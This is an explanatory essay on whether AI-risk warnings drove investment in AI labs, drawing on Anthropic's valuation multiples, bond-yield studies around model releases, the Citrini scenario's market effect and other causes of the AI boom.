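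Between early 2024 and November 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about 82-fold and its run-rate revenue rose about 920-fold, so sales growth more than accounts for the rise in valuation. If investors had kept paying 211 times run-rate revenue, the company would have been worth almost $17 trillion when it went public.

Anthropic's multiple fell from 21 to 19 between May and November 2026. During those months, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, Hubinger said publicly that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence, and Brown told investors that self-improvement would increase Anthropic's advantage. The fall is some evidence against the theory that warnings raised the price, although a young company's multiple normally falls because buyers expect growth to slow as it gets bigger. Anthropic's revenue growth did slow, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.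 That alone should have lowered the multiple, so some belief in self-improvement may have helped to hold it up.

Sales explain the *level* of the early prices much less well. At 20 times run-rate revenue, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.7 billion in early 2024, less than a tenth of the valuation investors paid. The rest of the price reflected expectations about the future, which could have included a self-improvement scenario but could equally have been a forecast of ordinary sales. By May 2026 the run rate was about two and a half times the 2024 valuation, so a buyer who had foreseen only the sales would have found the shares very cheap.

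Comparing companies also gives little sign that investors paid a premium for talk of superintelligence. Rolfes calculated in June 2026 that Databricks, which sells software for managing data, was valued at 24.8 times its revenue run rate, a higher multiple than Anthropic's, although Anthropic was growing far faster and talked much more about superintelligence. Revenue multiples somewhat overstate how highly investors valued Databricks relative to Anthropic, because software companies usually keep more of each dollar of sales than AI labs do. If Anthropic keeps 44 cents and Databricks keeps 75, investors paid about 47 times gross profit for Anthropic and 33 times for Databricks, a gap that Anthropic's faster growth could easily explain.

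The revenue isn't completely independent of investors' beliefs. Before the prospectus came out, Rolfes guessed that 15% to 30% of it might come from Amazon and Google, which are also shareholders. Anthropic also counts the full amount customers pay for Claude through a cloud company, including the cloud company's share. After adjusting for both, Rolfes thought the run rate might be only $25 billion to $35 billion, which would put the May price at 28 to 39 times sales. These adjustments make the multiple higher, but it probably still fell, since a tenfold fall is much larger than any of them.

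### Interest rates as a measure of belief

Share prices reflect investors' beliefs about both AI and particular companies. Interest rates depend less on which company succeeds, so economists have used them to study whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should want to save less. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to put money aside for then, and people who expect to be dead have none. If many investors thought this way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to persuade them to lend. A standard formula expresses the idea:

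Real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer to have things sooner, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2% a year, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10% instead, it rises to 11%. If they expect ordinary growth but a 3% risk of extinction each year, it rises to 6%.

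Expecting AI to cause either rapid growth or human extinction should raise real interest rates, which makes them an unusually convenient measure of whether investors believe warnings about AI. Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. In either case, the warnings had evidently not persuaded bond investors in general by 2023.

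Other economists doubt that the formula works for AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If AI let people buy extra decades of healthy life, for example, they might want to save more even though they expected to be richer. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which households differ in what they own. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in that model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Low rates might then mean that investors expect a boom but fear that others will get the gains.

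### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how US government bond yields changed around the release of new models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it repays. The first version used 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 revision uses 30, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to that of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The main window runs from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, since outside testers often see a model early.

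Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how large a change could arise by chance. They measured yields around random dates, with as many dates in each year as there were releases, and repeated this 5,000 times. They also divided the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, changed around each one. The predicted date for general AI moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13.

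Long-term yields on some bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress. With a window of 15 days on each side, random dates would produce a result that strong less than 1% of the time, even after correcting for testing many bonds at once. With the 30-day window, they would do so 4% of the time. Around the 13 disappointing releases, yields hardly moved more than chance would predict.

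On the simplest reading, each AI release lowered investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance they assigned to an extreme outcome (either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 points. This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. It would be odd for better AI to make investors expect less growth, or for evidence of faster progress to make them less worried about extinction.

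*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, suggests a less strange explanation, which is that government debt becomes safer if AI makes the economy grow, so buyers accept a lower return. Another is that wealthy people who gain from AI might save much of the money and bid up bond prices. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't distinguish between the explanations.

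*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) complicates all of them. It added models that anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases, and found that yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Across all the releases, the effect was roughly zero. If investors were reacting to AI's abilities alone, similar technology should have moved yields in the same direction. Investors may care about who will profit, or something unrelated to AI may explain part of the pattern. The paper also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, whereas that difference is central to the revised study.

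The combined effect is also implausibly large. Björkegren calculates that the first study's estimates imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged about 4.25%. Investors would have had to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by three percentage points to explain this fall. Few bond investors can have put that chance at 3% or more at the start of 2023.

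These studies are better evidence that investors pay some attention to AI than that they believe any particular story about it. They also test reactions to new models, which are news about what AI can do. None measured yields after a warning that came without a new model, such as the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed. Warnings could also have greatly influenced a few hundred venture investors without moving the market for US government debt, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars. Andrews and Farboodi also looked at share prices and found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved no differently around model releases than around random dates.

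### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026, a fictional scenario seemed to move share prices. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on a Sunday. It was written as a memo from June 2028, after very capable AI had replaced huge numbers of office workers. In the scenario, unemployment was at 10.2% and the S&P 500 was down 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026).

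On a Monday in 2026, the Dow Jones index fell 800 points, or a little under 2%. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that IBM lost 13% and that the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

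The case is useful because the memo contained no new model or data. But it warned about unemployment and a financial crisis and said little relevant to fears of losing control of AI, so it is only loosely comparable to the warnings that Yudkowsky or Hinton gave.

Investors were also selling these shares before the memo appeared. *Friday the 13th brings global selloff in stocks and gold* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.57% in a day as traders sold shares in companies exposed to AI, and that its software sector was already down 27% from the autumn. *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says that new abilities in Anthropic's Claude had by then helped wipe $2 trillion off the value of software companies. *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* (Guilfoyle, 2026) attributed Monday's losses only partly to the memo and also discussed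 Anthropic's Claude Code.

The pattern of losses can't show which of the two causes was responsible, because software companies would be hurt both by news that AI had become better at writing software and by a frightening story about AI replacing them. Finding out whether warnings of danger encouraged or discouraged investment in AI itself requires looking at the companies building it. According to *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash* (Turakhiya, 2026), the gains in the memo go to owners of computing power such as Nvidia. An investor who believed the memo therefore had a reason to sell IBM and buy Nvidia. Anthropic had no public share price, but investors more than doubled its valuation three months later, and by then its run rate had more than tripled.

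Many economists thought the scenario made no sense. Tyler Cowen objected that AI's owners can earn billions only if somebody can afford to buy what AI produces. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times made a similar point, and the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. The S&P 500 was down less than 2% over the month at the time, so the losses were mostly limited to particular companies. The episode is decent evidence that a vivid story can sway nervous investors for a day, but much weaker evidence that stories can direct investment for years.

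In October 2026, prediction markets implied that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% when Bloomberg reported the company's third-quarter revenue, according to Mowshowitz. Revenue had grown by about 45% in three months, which disappointed people. Anthropic's prospectus, which warned about existential risk, became public at around the same time, but Mowshowitz attributes the fall to the revenue.

### What else was drawing money into AI

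Before 2022 very few people made the case for general AI to investors, and many of those who did came from the small group that also worried about it. This makes the warnings a plausible cause of DeepMind's first funding, the donations that started OpenAI, and Anthropic's first two rounds. Even then, investors had other reasons. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, partly because it feared losing to Google. In an internal email that June, later made public in an antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he was "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in AI. His argument didn't require an intelligence explosion.

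Scaling results gave investors another reason to fund AI. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably with more data and compute. GPT-3 followed a few months later and could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for. An investor who had never heard of Bostrom could conclude from these results that a bigger model would probably be a better product.

Almost everyone else was then convinced when they saw ChatGPT. Within a year of its release, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google up to $2 billion. Anthropic's revenue for 2023 was only $41 million, so they can't have invested because of its existing sales. Microsoft was using OpenAI's models to win cloud customers, and Amazon, its largest rival in that business, had no frontier lab of its own. Google already had DeepMind, but both companies could expect Anthropic to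 spend much of the money on renting their computers.

By 2026 customer demand alone was a sufficient reason to invest in Anthropic. According to the analysis Hetzscholdt published, the company's net revenue retention was roughly 900%, meaning that existing customers paid about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Rolfes had estimated 140%. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in a year, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It is unlikely that many businesses increased their spending ninefold on a tool they didn't find useful, although some may have bought Claude because they feared falling behind, as Merchant's argument about marketing would suggest.

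Rivalry with China also predates most of the warnings that reached investors. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and fear of China has given American politicians a reason to support data centers ever since. The rivalry probably explains government policy better than it explains who bought Anthropic's shares. It also overlaps with the intelligence explosion narrative, because losing a race matters much more if the winner's lead can grow until nobody can catch up.

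The other causes of investment are also hard to separate from the warnings. Amodei and several of his future co-founders at Anthropic helped write the 2020 paper on scaling while at OpenAI, which might not have existed without the warnings. OpenAI also built ChatGPT. If the warnings led to OpenAI, they also contributed indirectly to the investment that followed ChatGPT, even though the investors who rushed in after 2022 were responding to a product.

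How much investment the warnings caused depends on how much later it would have happened without them. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and were likely to spend about twice that in 2026. When spending doubles every year, starting six months earlier makes it about 41% higher at any given date. If the warnings brought the boom forward by six months, those companies would have spent about $540 billion in 2026 without them, rather than $760 billion. On that assumption, the warnings would account for $220 billion of spending in 2026, although hardly any of the executives who approved it would have mentioned the warnings.

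The $220 billion estimate is probably too high. Google had already invented the transformer and built a capable chatbot, and chips would have kept improving without OpenAI. A boom that started six months later would have had better hardware from the start and could have caught up quickly. If so, the early warnings would have changed spending a good deal in 2023 but very little in 2026.
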